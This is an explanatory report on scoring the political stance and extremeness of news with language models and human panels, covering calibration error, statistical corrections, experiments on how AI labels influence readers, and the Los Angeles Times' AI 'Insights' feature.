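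Some evidence suggests the error isn't that large. The research assistants' scores were close to GPT-4o's in value as well as in rank order, and ABC, CBS and NBC had median scores between 49.5 and 50. But a conservative critic could reply that the assistants put neutral in the same wrong place as the model, and that the three networks lean slightly left. If neutral coverage really scored 54.6, the networks' scores would be to the left of neutral. Adding a sixth model wouldn't settle the argument, because its scores would also depend on an assumption about where the centre is.

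Changes over time are much more reliable than levels. MSNBC's average moved 11.8 points to the left between the two periods, and it would have moved just as far if every score were five points too high. The gap between two stations is also unaffected if the error is the same for both. Researchers who need the level can correct it with a sample of human scores. The corrected scores will take their centre from the raters, so the choice of raters matters more for this purpose than the choice of model.

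## Can extremeness be scored reliably?

Extremeness is harder to score than direction. If an article that belongs at +4 is scored at +2, the score still places it on the right, but its extremeness is off by two points. People also use "extreme" for several different properties, and a left-right score measures only one of them.

### Four meanings of "extreme"

Researchers usually score an article's extremeness as its distance from the midpoint of the scale. But an article can also be extreme because its position is far from public opinion, because its language is intense, or because it supports something outside democratic norms, such as overturning an election.

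Two invented articles show how an article can have some of these properties without the others. The first is a calm, courteous essay that proposes letting retired judges, not voters, choose the president, and it takes no side between the parties. The second is a furious column that calls Republican senators "bloodsuckers" for blocking a cap on the price of insulin, a policy that 80 per cent of voters in this example support.

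| Meaning of "extreme" | Calm essay | Furious column |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the midpoint | 0 (stance score 0) | 4 (stance score −4) |
| Distance from public opinion | Large | Small |
| Intensity of language | Low | High |
| Outside democratic norms | Yes | No |

A news application that warned readers about articles four or more points from the midpoint would flag the column and let the essay through.

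Each property needs its own measurement. Researchers need survey data to measure how far an article is from public opinion, and that distance changes when opinion does. A left-right scale can't replace the survey data. Braghieri and colleagues anchored theirs on members of Congress, using rankings by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, so its ends mark the edges of Congress in 2019. Measuring support for undemocratic positions requires a separate question, with a written list of the norms that count.

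Dutta and colleagues measured intensity separately. They found inflammatory language in 33.6 per cent of Fox News segments, 18.1 per cent of MSNBC's and 10.5 per cent of CNN's. The stations rank in the same order by average distance from the midpoint, so intensity and distance can rise together across stations even though they differ in the invented articles. However, the intensity labels are rough. GPT-4o agreed with only 53 per cent of the inflammatory labels that the study's small network gave to test segments.

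### Random error looks like extremeness

Suppose an article's true stance is 0, the midpoint of the scale, and the scorer's errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. Over many such articles, errors to the left and right cancel, so the average stance score is close to 0. Distances from the midpoint are never negative, so they don't cancel. Their average is √(2/π), or about 0.8 points, even though every article is neutral.

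| True distance from the midpoint | Average measured distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 3.00 |

Scoring errors barely inflate the measured extremeness of an article two points from the midpoint, because they rarely move its score to the other side. Near the midpoint, the inflation makes real differences look smaller. A neutral publisher and one whose articles are all one point to the left differ by a full point, but their measured extremeness differs by only 0.37. A publisher whose articles are hard to score will also look more extreme than an equally neutral one whose articles are easy to score.

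Researchers can reduce this inflation by scoring each article several times and averaging the scores before calculating the distance. With four independent scores per article, the inflated distance of 0.8 falls to 0.4. Repeated runs of one model reduce it less because they share many of their errors. Scoring more articles doesn't help, since each one adds its own inflated distance.

Researchers with two independent scores for each article can remove the inflation from a group average. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two scores and *m* is the midpoint, they average this product over all the articles:

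(*s*₁ − *m*) × (*s*₂ − *m*)

For neutral articles, the two scorers' errors are unrelated, so the product of their signed distances from the midpoint averages 0. For articles whose true score is three points from the midpoint, the product averages 9, the square of that distance. The method is of little use for judging a single article, and it fails if both scorers make the same mistakes.

Choosing articles because of their extreme scores causes a related problem. Some of them really are extreme, and others are milder articles with a large error in the same direction. If true scores and errors are both normally distributed, the best estimate of an article's true score is:

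average of all articles + reliability × (score − average of all articles)

At a reliability of 0.5, an article that scores 4 points from the average probably has a true score about 2 points from it. The two experts' ratings of articles for Braghieri and colleagues originally correlated at 0.56, so their combined rating has a reliability of about 0.72. An article they placed 2.5 points from the average would therefore have a true score about 1.8 points from it. A list of "the year's most extreme articles" will nearly always overstate how extreme they are, and a fresh set of independent ratings would show by how much.

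### Trained models pull scores toward the middle

Models trained to minimise squared error have the opposite fault and score extreme articles as too moderate. Suppose a model can't tell from the wording whether an article belongs at +1 or +5, and articles like it are at +1 three times as often. Guessing +5 would risk a large penalty, so the model does best by predicting the average, +2. The error is largest for rare, extreme articles, because the model has seen few examples of them and many milder articles that look similar.

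Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe this effect in models that estimate household wealth in Africa from satellite images. The models made poor places look richer than they were and rich places poorer. The researchers represent the shrinkage as:

prediction = *k* × true value + *m* + random error

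Here *m* is a constant and *k* lies between 0 and 1. Any difference between two groups shrinks to *k* times its true size. If *k* is 0.6, two newspapers that are really 4 points apart will appear 2.4 points apart.

One remedy is to estimate *k* and *m* from labelled examples held back from training, then subtract *m* from each prediction and divide by *k*. This restores group averages but enlarges the random error, which is also divided by *k*. If a researcher then measured each article's distance from the midpoint, the distances would tend to be too large instead of too small. Pettersson and colleagues also propose a correction based on how common each predicted value is. It estimates the average true value behind each prediction, and these averages are always less spread out than the true values.

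The television study's small network shrinks scores for segments more than scores for whole episodes. Its segment scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.896, and R² was 0.803, almost exactly the square of that correlation. R² equals the squared correlation only when a model pulls its scores toward the average in the way just described, and here the figures imply a *k* of about 0.80. A segment that GPT-4o placed 30 points from the average would get a score about 24 points from it. The same calculation gives about 0.95 for whole episodes, so shrinkage hardly affects comparisons between episodes or stations, but it does affect claims about the most partisan segments.

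Averaging several models' scores can also leave the ends of a scale empty. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 22 language models place 23,228 arguments from *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right). They then averaged the scores of twelve of the models. Among the arguments they considered for human comparison, all clearly political, none averaged in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. The averaging probably contributed, because an argument can average below 10 only if nearly all the models give it a very low score, but the programme may also have broadcast nothing that extreme.

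### Prompted models favour a few numbers

A language model that answers with a number often uses only part of the scale, though it doesn't necessarily shrink its scores. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, tested models on the negativity of campaign advertisements, fear of immigration in survey answers, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama 3.3 gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models tend to choose multiples of 5 or 10. Training data may be one cause, since "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" in one large collection of training text.

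Bunching of scores matters most at category boundaries. Dutta and colleagues count scores from 40 to 60 as neutral. If a model gives many segments a score of exactly 60, moving the boundary from 60 to 59 would reclassify all of them as conservative.

A model's scores can correlate highly with people's and still have large errors. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 put the advertisements in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91, but Llama's typical error was more than twice Qwen's (0.29 against 0.13, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1). Llama would be adequate for finding the most negative advertisements but a poor choice for measuring how much more negative they were than the rest.

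In other scoring tasks, the distortion can be toward the middle of the scale or away from it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares human and automated ratings of traits such as grammar and cohesion. When one person's rating rose by a level, another person's rose by half a level on average, while the automated ratings rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 of a level. In *PRAIB* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of scientific papers, the models avoided the middle scores that human reviewers prefer and mostly gave 7s and 8s out of 10. A correction estimated for one model and task therefore can't safely be applied to another.

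Scores also depend on the numerical scale. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored identical answers on thirteen scales, and the averages differed even after conversion to a common range. An article that gets −4 on a scale from −5 to +5 may therefore not get the equivalent score of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

One way to reduce bunching is to use the probabilities behind the answer. Before a model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each possible one. If it gives +3 a probability of 0.5, +4 a probability of 0.3 and +5 a probability of 0.2, its most likely answer is +3, but the weighted average is:

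(3 × 0.5) + (4 × 0.3) + (5 × 0.2) = 3.7

Licht and colleagues found that these weighted scores were usually better than the single most likely answer. Weighting barely changed Llama 3.3's scores, because that model put nearly all the probability on one number. The method is hard to use with commercial models. For more than 90 per cent of texts, OpenAI's service did not return GPT-4o's probabilities for all nine possible scores. Asking for an explanation before the score, as the Media Bias Detector does, can also distort the probabilities.

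A wide spread in a model's probabilities doesn't reliably show that people would disagree. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports correlations of −0.01 to 0.36 between the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities and the spread of human judgements.

### Comparing articles in pairs

Researchers can avoid numbers altogether by showing a model or a person two articles and asking which is further to the right. They then need a way to turn many such answers into scores. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each article a position *z* and assumes:

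chance that article *i* is judged further right than article *j* = *e*^*zᵢ* / (*e*^*zᵢ* + *e*^*zⱼ*)

When two articles at the same position are compared, each is judged further right half the time. An article one unit to the right of another is judged further right 73 per cent of the time, and an article two units to the right, 88 per cent. A computer finds the positions that best fit all the answers. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) used this method to place American federal agencies on a liberal-conservative scale, partly because it doesn't depend on how a model assigns numerical scores.

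People generally find it easier to compare two texts than to rate one. Robinson and colleagues had crowd workers compare 934 pairs drawn from 100 of the *Question Time* arguments, and the best model's ranking agreed with theirs at an alpha of 0.86. The advantage of comparisons is smaller for models. Licht and colleagues found that comparisons beat plain scores, but that weighted scores with five worked examples in the prompt did as well or better. Scoring also requires fewer judgments, since 1,000 articles form 499,500 possible pairs, although researchers can compare just a sample. Small models trained on about 2,000 human comparisons roughly matched the best prompted models. None of these tests measured left-right stance.

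A more basic limitation of using pairwise scoring for extremeness is that the comparisons don't establish a midpoint. Adding 10 to every *z* leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons can show that one article is to the right of another, but not whether either is right of centre. Researchers could include articles that a human panel has judged neutral and measure distances from those, but the panel would then decide where the centre is. They could also ask directly which of two articles is more extreme, but they would first have to say which meaning of "extreme" they intend.

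### Do extreme articles spread further on Facebook?

Braghieri and colleagues found that 11 per cent of centrist articles from 2019 were shared publicly on Facebook at least 100 times, compared with more than 40 per cent of extreme articles (those at least 2 points from the centre).

Random scoring error probably makes this ratio too small. It puts some moderate articles in the extreme group and some extreme ones in the moderate group, which brings the two sharing rates closer together. Errors related to sharing could make the ratio too large. If heated language both raises an article's extremeness score and makes people share it, part of the ratio reflects how intense the article's language is rather than how extreme its stance is.

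The popularity of opinion pieces can't explain the whole fourfold gap. The study's article counts imply that about 29 per cent of opinion pieces passed the sharing threshold, compared with 20 per cent of other articles.

Moving the midpoint would not change the finding much. The study's scores run from −2.5 to +2.5, so 5 points on a 100-point scale correspond to 0.25. If neutral were at +0.25, an article scored +2 would be 1.75 points from the centre and would no longer count as extreme, while one scored −2 still would. But the sharing rate rises toward both ends of the scale, so articles far from the centre would still be shared more often.

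Claims about which side is more extreme are less secure. The model scored 5 per cent of all articles at −2 or below and 6 per cent at +2 or above, but dropping the articles scored exactly +2 could easily reverse that order. Some evidence suggests that the model's midpoint is about right, though. Ad Fontes Media's politically balanced panels had rated some of the articles that the model scored 0, and their average rating was −0.04, very close to the centre.

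### Moving the midpoint in the television study

The television study depends much more on the midpoint, because it compares a station on the right with stations on the left. The table shows how far each station's average for 2017 to 2020 would be from neutral if the midpoint moved by 5 points.

| True neutral point | Fox News | MSNBC | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 24.9 | 15.7 | 8.0 |
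| 55 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 13.0 |

Fox is nearly three times as far from the center as MSNBC in the first row, but slightly closer to the center than MSNBC in the last. CNN goes from almost neutral to clearly left-leaning, even though none of the scores have changed.

The same shift would narrow the gap the study found between Fox, where more than 90 per cent of episodes were clearly partisan, and MSNBC, where about 55 per cent were. With neutral at 55, the neutral range would run from 45 to 65 instead of 40 to 60, so some Fox episodes would count as neutral and some MSNBC episodes would count as liberal.

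When Dutta and colleagues corrected their regression with the human coders' labels, it predicted a score of 46.2 (95 per cent confidence interval about 42 to 51) for a segment with none of the eight rhetorical features. That score may be where the coders put the centre. If so, Fox is even further from neutral, relative to MSNBC, than the study reports. But a segment can lack all eight features and still favour a side through its choice of facts.

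The comparison with ABC, CBS and NBC is much safer. Those stations are so near 50 that a 5-point shift in either direction would still leave them closer to neutral than Fox or MSNBC. Random error inflates distances most for stations near the centre, and shrinkage reduces them most for stations far from it, so both would make the gap look smaller than it is.

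## What happens when readers are shown a score?

Readers who see an automated stance label often shift their own judgment of the article's stance towards it, even when the label contradicts the outlet's rating. Labels have much weaker effects on how biased people think an article is, and several experiments found no effect.

### Judging the same item twice

In August 2024 Wang and colleagues had their 124 crowd workers label each of three short news items as left, centre or right and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. The workers then read the item again, this time with GPT-4o's label and explanation, and gave a new label and confidence rating. The explanation was one sentence for half of the workers and three bullet points for the other half. Nobody saw the publisher's name.

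Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75. The rise was 0.46 points when GPT-4o's label matched the outlet's and 0.45 points when it didn't.

The workers changed their label in 51 of 372 decisions, usually to GPT-4o's label. They had initially disagreed with the model in 144 decisions, and they switched to its label in 42 of these and to the remaining label in 6. In the 228 decisions where they had initially agreed with it, they changed their label only 3 times.

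| | Decisions | Matched the outlet's label before seeing GPT-4o's | Matched it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o matched the outlet's label | 184 | 125 (68%) | 140 (76%) |
| GPT-4o chose another label | 188 | 48 (26%) | 33 (18%) |
| All | 372 | 173 (47%) | 173 (47%) |

The gains and losses cancelled exactly, so anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that GPT-4o had no effect.

Workers changed labels more often after a detailed explanation (37 of 186, or 20 per cent) than after a brief one (14 of 186, or 8 per cent). The odds of a change were about three times as high with the detailed explanation, though confidence rose by about the same amount with both.

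For the detailed version, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to focus on "the strongest and most obvious indicators", so a worker might see three reasons for "left" and none for "centre". They suggest prompting the model to give reasons for all three labels, but they did not test this.

Some workers resisted. One complained that the AI was "focusing on the policy being discussed, not how it is being discussed", a mistake that GPT models do make. Another thought that their own feelings about Donald Trump kept them from being unbiased, but that the AI could be. Readers who think this way may defer to a model most on the subjects where its own political lean would do the most damage.

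### How much of the change was due to GPT-4o?

The experiment had no group that reread the items without AI, and rereading alone could raise confidence. In *Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024), readers practised spotting bias with the help of human or AI labels. Even a control group that only rated sentences and articles showed a training effect.

The switches are better evidence of the model's influence. Rereading alone probably doesn't explain why 42 of the 48 workers' switches went from an opposing label to GPT-4o's, unless that label was also the natural second choice. It also can't easily explain the gap between workers shown brief explanations and those shown detailed ones, because both groups reread the items.

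Other differences between the two groups could explain part of that gap. The brief and detailed versions carried different labels for 8 items, but leaving those items out barely changed the odds ratio, which was still 2.9. The detailed group had also started out less confident, which may have made it easier to persuade, but the ratio was 3.2 after the researchers adjusted for this and other differences. The main uncertainty comes from having only 51 switches, which gives the original ratio a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 6.9.

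The items were also very short. A reader with the full article would have more evidence to weigh against the explanation and might follow it less often.

There is also no agreed right answer, so the fall from 26 to 18 per cent is not clear evidence that a wrong label did harm. Before they saw any AI output, workers had already chosen GPT-4o's label in 55 per cent of those decisions, about twice as often as the outlet's. Some of the items may not have leaned the same way as their publisher. However, the two trained researchers agreed with the outlet's label on most of the 60 items. The experiment therefore shows that readers moved towards the model's label, but not how often they were wrong to do so.

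### Why later agreement isn't independent evidence

Agreement among the workers also rose, from an average alpha of 0.18 to 0.28. The workers had just seen the same label for most items, so their higher agreement is weaker evidence than usual that they understood the task better.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.5 with each reader's own scores, readers' scores correlate at 0.5 with each other, and all the scores are equally spread out. Each reader then sees the model's score and moves 40 per cent of the way towards it:

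reported score = 0.6 × reader's own score + 0.4 × model's score

When readers are shown a score, the correlation between the model and a reader rises to 0.80, and the correlation between two readers rises to 0.76. These are the two usual checks, so the model looks much better even though it is no more accurate.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, used a control group to measure how AI suggestions affect people's labels. Their 410 crowd workers labelled excerpts from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. For the New York conversations, the majority labels of people who saw no suggestions included 40 per cent of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. When people saw the suggestions first, the figure was 81 to 87 per cent, whether or not the screen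 said that they came from AI.

The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 output against both sets of human labels. Its average F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared in 4 of 200 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

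Finding themes in conversations is a different task from scoring news, and trained coders may be harder to sway. But these workers were swayed even though they reviewed every suggestion and could reject any of them, so human review alone doesn't make labels independent of the suggestions. The same caution applies to the Media Bias Detector's first validation, in which students saw GPT-4o's analysis before judging its score.

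### Do stance labels make articles seem more biased?

Readers seem to treat an article's stance and its fairness as separate questions.

In *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022) gave each of 985 Americans one slanted article about guns or abortion. They randomly added any combination of three aids: a warning about media bias before the article, highlights on biased passages with short explanations, and a left-right bar after the article showing the outlet's AllSides rating.

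The warning and the highlights made people rate the article as more biased. The bar, which is meant to convey stance, had no significant effect on those ratings, but people who saw it placed the liberal and conservative articles slightly further apart politically.

*Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) tested whether such aids teach people to spot slanted wording by themselves. Its 214 American participants read nine short statements about Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, most of them with one of six indicators. They then marked the biased words in six statements about abortion, with no help.

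| Indicator seen earlier | Match with experts' marked words (F1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| Outlet's left-right label | 0.45 |
| Biased words highlighted | 0.51 |
| Gauge of biased words, marked low, medium or high | 0.53 |
| Bar showing the same percentage, with no categories | 0.43 |

Only the highlights and the gauge did significantly better than no indicator. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the left-right label. The plain bar made statements seem less biased, perhaps because a bar that is 30 per cent full looks low to readers who don't know that 30 per cent is a lot. A stance score could mislead readers similarly if its scale isn't explained.

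In both experiments, readers' own politics still affected how they judged bias. In the earlier one, people saw more bias in articles that opposed their views, with or without the aids. In the later one, liberals and conservatives were both worse at distinguishing biased words from neutral ones when a statement agreed with their side. None of the aids that Spinde and colleagues tested changed people's attitudes to guns or abortion.

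### True labels and false ones

Those two experiments labelled outlets. In *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news*, Bruchmann, Vincent and Folks (2023) instead labelled an article, in the style of NoBias, a browser extension that rates articles automatically. They gave 352 liberals and conservatives a neutral article labelled left, centre or right, or with no label. The label had no effect on how biased readers thought the article was, or in which direction.

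In a second experiment, 533 partisans read a left-leaning or right-leaning article with the correct label, a false "centre" label or no label. Again the labels did not change how much bias people saw. They had some effects on perceived direction and credibility, but these followed no consistent pattern across the two experiments.

People who read the left-leaning articles even rated the false "centre" label as more accurate than the "left" one (5.22 against 4.56 out of 7). They may have been right, because NoBias detects phrases typical of liberals and conservatives, a method that can misjudge news. The researchers had not checked its labels with human readers.

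False labels had more effect when people saw only headlines. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines. One group saw Ground News's labels for political leaning and another saw them reversed. With the real labels, people rated headlines from their own side as more accurate. With the reversed labels, this difference shrank or flipped, so people must have been relying partly on the label. Someone who has read only a headline has less reason to doubt the label than someone who has read the whole article.

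The real labels also raised perceived accuracy overall, although a label of "left" or "right" doesn't indicate whether a headline is true. The labels were less persuasive to conservatives than to liberals or moderates, and made conservatives less willing to share the headlines.

### Choosing what to read

*To label or not to label* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) found that stance labels may strengthen people's tendency to pick articles they expect to agree with, although publishers of the labels often hope that readers will use them to find opposing views. The labels could also make fake news look more trustworthy and less extreme.

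Bruchmann and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to choose different articles if they used such labels in future, on a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (extremely likely).

| | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 4.55 | 4.99 | 3.73 |
| Conservatives | 4.08 | 5.26 | 5.17 |

Both groups preferred articles from their own side to articles from the other, but centrist articles were at least as popular as those from their own side. Labels might therefore lead some partisans to read more centrist articles and fewer from the other side. These are only stated intentions, however, and people may have chosen "centre" because it sounds open-minded.

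The user study for the Media Bias Detector has a similar limit. News consumers watched a short video and then had five minutes to explore a topic of their choice on the dashboard. Wang, Haider and colleagues considered this too short to change deeply held views about media bias, so they also asked participants whether using the tool over time might change them. The answers are predictions that only a longer trial could test.

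### Labels for reliability

A reliability label shows readers how far they can trust a source or story, whichever side it favours, so results for these labels may not apply to stance scores.

In the headline experiment, a third group saw ChatGPT's label for each headline: accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. Readers' perceptions of accuracy closely followed these labels. Hoq and colleagues present this as evidence that AI can persuade people more broadly than institutions such as Ground News. But a fair comparison would need both sources to give the same kind of label, and ChatGPT's labels were about accuracy while Ground News's were about political leaning.

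*What's in a Label?*, an experiment with partisan news brands and stories, also found that negative credibility labels may be effective. Gao and colleagues found that credibility labels had only limited effects on selective reading and on readers' ability to recognise fake news.

Effects on a single rating may not last or change behaviour. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested this over several weeks in 2020. The researchers paid a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts green or red shields beside news sources in search results and social media feeds. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968.

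On average, the shields did not measurably change how much unreliable news people read, their belief in popular false claims or their trust in the media. The experiment was large enough to detect small effects, of about a tenth of a standard deviation. One reason reading showed no measurable change is that about two-thirds of the tracked participants had visited no unreliable news site before the trial.

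Among the tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets, the average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4 per cent during the trial and by 8.6 per cent in the two weeks after the free labels ended. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and dividing people into ten groups makes a striking result more likely to arise by chance. The result is still a good reason to run another trial with heavy readers of unreliable news.

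Some designs mix reliability with stance. One of the six indicators in the Twitter experiment was a trust score of up to six shields, based half on the share of biased words and half on how far the outlet was from the political centre. An accurate, plainly worded report from a strongly partisan outlet would therefore lose shields because of the outlet's politics. People who saw this score reported the lowest average trust of any group (3.80), while those who saw the outlet's left-right label reported the highest (4.37). Each of these groups had only 28 people, so chance may explain part of the gap.

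## Should scores be presented to readers as an objective standard?

A stance score is not an objective standard, because someone chooses what it measures and where the centre lies. Publishers can still honestly present it as an estimate if readers know what it measures and how large its errors are. Journalists and the companies that rate their work disagree about whether to show these estimates beside articles. The disagreement became very public when the owner of the *Los Angeles Times* decided to label articles in his own newspaper.

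### The *Los Angeles Times* and its "bias meter"

Patrick Soon-Shiong bought the Los Angeles Times in 2018. Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, he stopped its editorial board from endorsing Kamala Harris, and about 20,000 subscribers cancelled. That December he announced a "bias meter" on a podcast hosted by Scott Jennings, a Republican commentator who also wrote for the paper. The Independent's *LA Times staff outraged and columnist quits over owner's plan* reports that he said the meter would help readers see that an article's source "has some level of bias", and that they could press a button to get both sides of the story.

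He described the meter in more detail to one of his own reporters for *Patrick Soon-Shiong's controversial shakeup at the L.A. Times* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). It would sit above an article and use AI technology from his medical businesses to place the article on a scale from "far left" to "far right". He had told Jennings it would cover both news and opinion, but he now limited it to editorials and opinion columns. He also planned to run it on 50 years of the paper's editorials and columns and publish the results.

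The journalists' union objected that the owner had accused his staff of bias "without offering evidence or examples". Harry Litman, the senior legal columnist, resigned in protest at the owner's conduct in general, not only the meter.

On 3 March 2025, Soon-Shiong announced new features, some of them AI-generated, in *A letter to readers* (2025). According to CTV News, Soon-Shiong wrote that any article containing opinion, including reviews and news commentary, would carry the label "Voices". Some of these articles would also get "Insights", which combined a label placing the article on the political spectrum with AI-generated opposing views. The newsroom did not review either part. AllSides, a company that rates news outlets, quotes a union official, Matt Hamilton, who doubted that analysis "unvetted by editorial staff" would do much to increase readers' trust.

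A problem with the feature emerged within a day. On 25 February, before Insights launched, the columnist Gustavo Arellano had written about a Ku Klux Klan rally that drew over 20,000 people in Anaheim, California, a century earlier. He argued that the city should remember its history with the Klan. TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* quotes a note that Insights added, which said that local histories occasionally presented the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat".

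The paper removed Insights from the column on 4 March. According to the headline of a CNN report listed in the AI Incident Database, the owner did not know about the note until hours later.

In a follow-up on 7 March, Arellano pointed out that news reports had quoted only part of the note, and he put its last four words in italics, as TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter* recounts. The full note seems to criticise the local histories for playing down the Klan's danger, but without those four words it seems to repeat their view. Even so, the note appeared as a counterpoint to a column about remembering the Klan, so readers could easily take even the full version as a defence of the Klan.

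In April the managing editor, Hector Becerra, told a meeting that the note had not defended the Klan but that clumsy writing had made it seem soft. He was also relieved that there was "no real bias meter". TheWrap confirmed that the meter had never launched and that Insights was still in use on some opinion pieces, though not on news. The meter and Insights differ less than this suggests, because Insights also placed articles on a left-right scale, though without a dial.

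In July 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Times Insights* page still described the feature in the present tense and invited feedback, so the paper had probably not withdrawn it by then. The page doesn't show how many articles carried the feature or whether it was still running at the end of the year.

### The label and the counterarguments

Most of the early criticism concerned the generated counterarguments. A perfectly accurate stance label would not have prevented the Klan note, because a program designed to generate opposing views will try to do so even when a column says that a city should not forget the Klan. Techdirt's *The LA Times' Political Rating "AI" Is A Silly Joke* (2025) describes a less serious case, in which Insights answered a column about the dangers of unregulated AI with a defence of AI. An editor could have decided column by column whether a counterargument was worth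 printing.

The columnist Matt K. Lewis had the opposite experience. He told the Associated Press, in a report the Dayton Daily News ran as *Don't like a columnist's opinion?*, that he found the counterpoints to his work "very fair" but objected to the label. Insights had labelled his column on the cruelty of the second Trump administration "center-left", although Lewis calls himself a Reagan Republican.

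The label may have been right, since it described one column, and a conservative can write a column that helps Democrats. An attack on a Republican president would normally score to the left on a party scale like the Media Bias Detector's, but it could score to the right on a scale of political philosophy if Lewis was defending conservative principles he thought the president had abandoned. In describing Insights, the paper mentions only "the political spectrum", so readers can't tell which scale Insights used.

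The stated purpose also changed. In December, Soon-Shiong promised to reveal bias. According to the later description, Insights only identifies where an article's views "may fall" on the political spectrum and does not judge the quality of the journalism. This claim is easier to defend because stance and bias differ, but readers who first heard of the feature as a bias meter may not have noticed the change.

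Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, objected to the label even when it is accurate. He argued that it makes opinion pieces less persuasive by making readers more reluctant to change their minds. A conservative who might have found an argument for rent control convincing could resist it after seeing it labeled as the other side's view.

Benton's claim is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on Insights. In an experiment by Spinde and colleagues, a left-right bar did not change readers' attitudes to guns or abortion, but readers saw the bar only after they had read the article. Readers of the *Los Angeles Times* had to click a button to open Insights, so many may also have read the column first. A label at the top, as the December plan described, would test the claim better.

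### AllSides' criticism and its business

AllSides welcomed Insights as a small step toward transparency but criticised how the newspaper had introduced it. AllSides would have started with news, where it considers balance more important, and wanted people to check the AI's ratings. It also rated 33 articles itself and placed more than a third of them further left than Insights did. According to AllSides, the AI had a left-leaning bias that made the newspaper's liberal articles look closer to the centre.

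A scorer with its midpoint too far left would produce that pattern, but so could ordinary disagreement. AllSides doesn't report how many of the 33 articles it placed further right than the paper did. If it placed 12 further left and none further right, the scorer is probably tilted, because 12 disagreements would all go the same way by chance only about once in 2,000 times. There would be no sign of a tilt if it also placed 12 further right. Readers would also need to know how AllSides chose the articles, and whether its panel or its own AI tool rated them.

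Lewis made the opposite complaint, implying that the label had put him too far left. Both complaints could be justified, because a scorer can rate liberal columns in general as less left-wing than they are and still treat any attack on Trump as left-wing.

AllSides has a commercial interest in the dispute, which it partly discloses. It advised the paper from November 2024 to February 2025 and gave it access to AllSides data, but Insights did not use AllSides technology. AllSides also sells a rival service, the AllSides Bias Checker, whose AI ratings a politically mixed team has tested and calibrated. Its main recommendation is to combine AI with a politically balanced team, which is how its own product works. The recommendation could still be right, but AllSides could make its comparison much more convincing by publishing the 33 articles with both sets of ratings, so that people without a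 commercial interest could check them.

### What a politically mixed panel can certify

At AllSides, trained reviewers from the left, centre and right examine an outlet's content, and members of the public rate articles in surveys that hide the source. The company describes the result as the average judgement of all Americans. Ad Fontes Media relies on politically mixed panels of three analysts.

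*Bias Busters* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, shows how seriously AllSides takes the mix of political views on its staff. Staff members introduced themselves to the reporter by their politics ("lean-left", "right-biased"), and the company regularly questions them about their views. One editor said that his colleagues' opinions often struck him as crazy when he joined, but that he now understands many more people's worldviews.

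That is good for the office, but it may make the panel less useful as a sample. People who have discussed the news together for years may come to judge it more like one another and less like the voters they are supposed to represent. Blind surveys are a sensible check because their participants haven't spent years agreeing on a standard with the staff.

If a conservative, a centrist and a liberal independently place an article near the middle, the publisher can fairly claim that people with different politics see it as near the middle. A single AI score can't support that claim. But the panel's agreement doesn't show that the article is true, that it left out nothing important, or that the middle is the right place to be. All three raters could also share an assumption, for example that their country's foreign policy is well meant, and none of them would question it.

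A standard tied to public opinion also changes over time. Suppose a third of Americans supported a policy in 2005 and two-thirds supported it in 2025. An article arguing for the policy might have seemed clearly left-wing in 2005 and moderate in 2025. Both ratings would accurately describe how the public saw the article, but we would not expect an objective standard to rate the same article differently.

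Payments from news organisations also complicate certification. CJR reports that AllSides now earns most of its revenue from services to clients, including *Newsweek*, the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer, and that it awards an "AllSides Balance Certification" to newsrooms that pass its audit. AllSides says that *Newsweek*, Spectrum News and Straight Arrow News earned centre or balanced ratings after using its tools.

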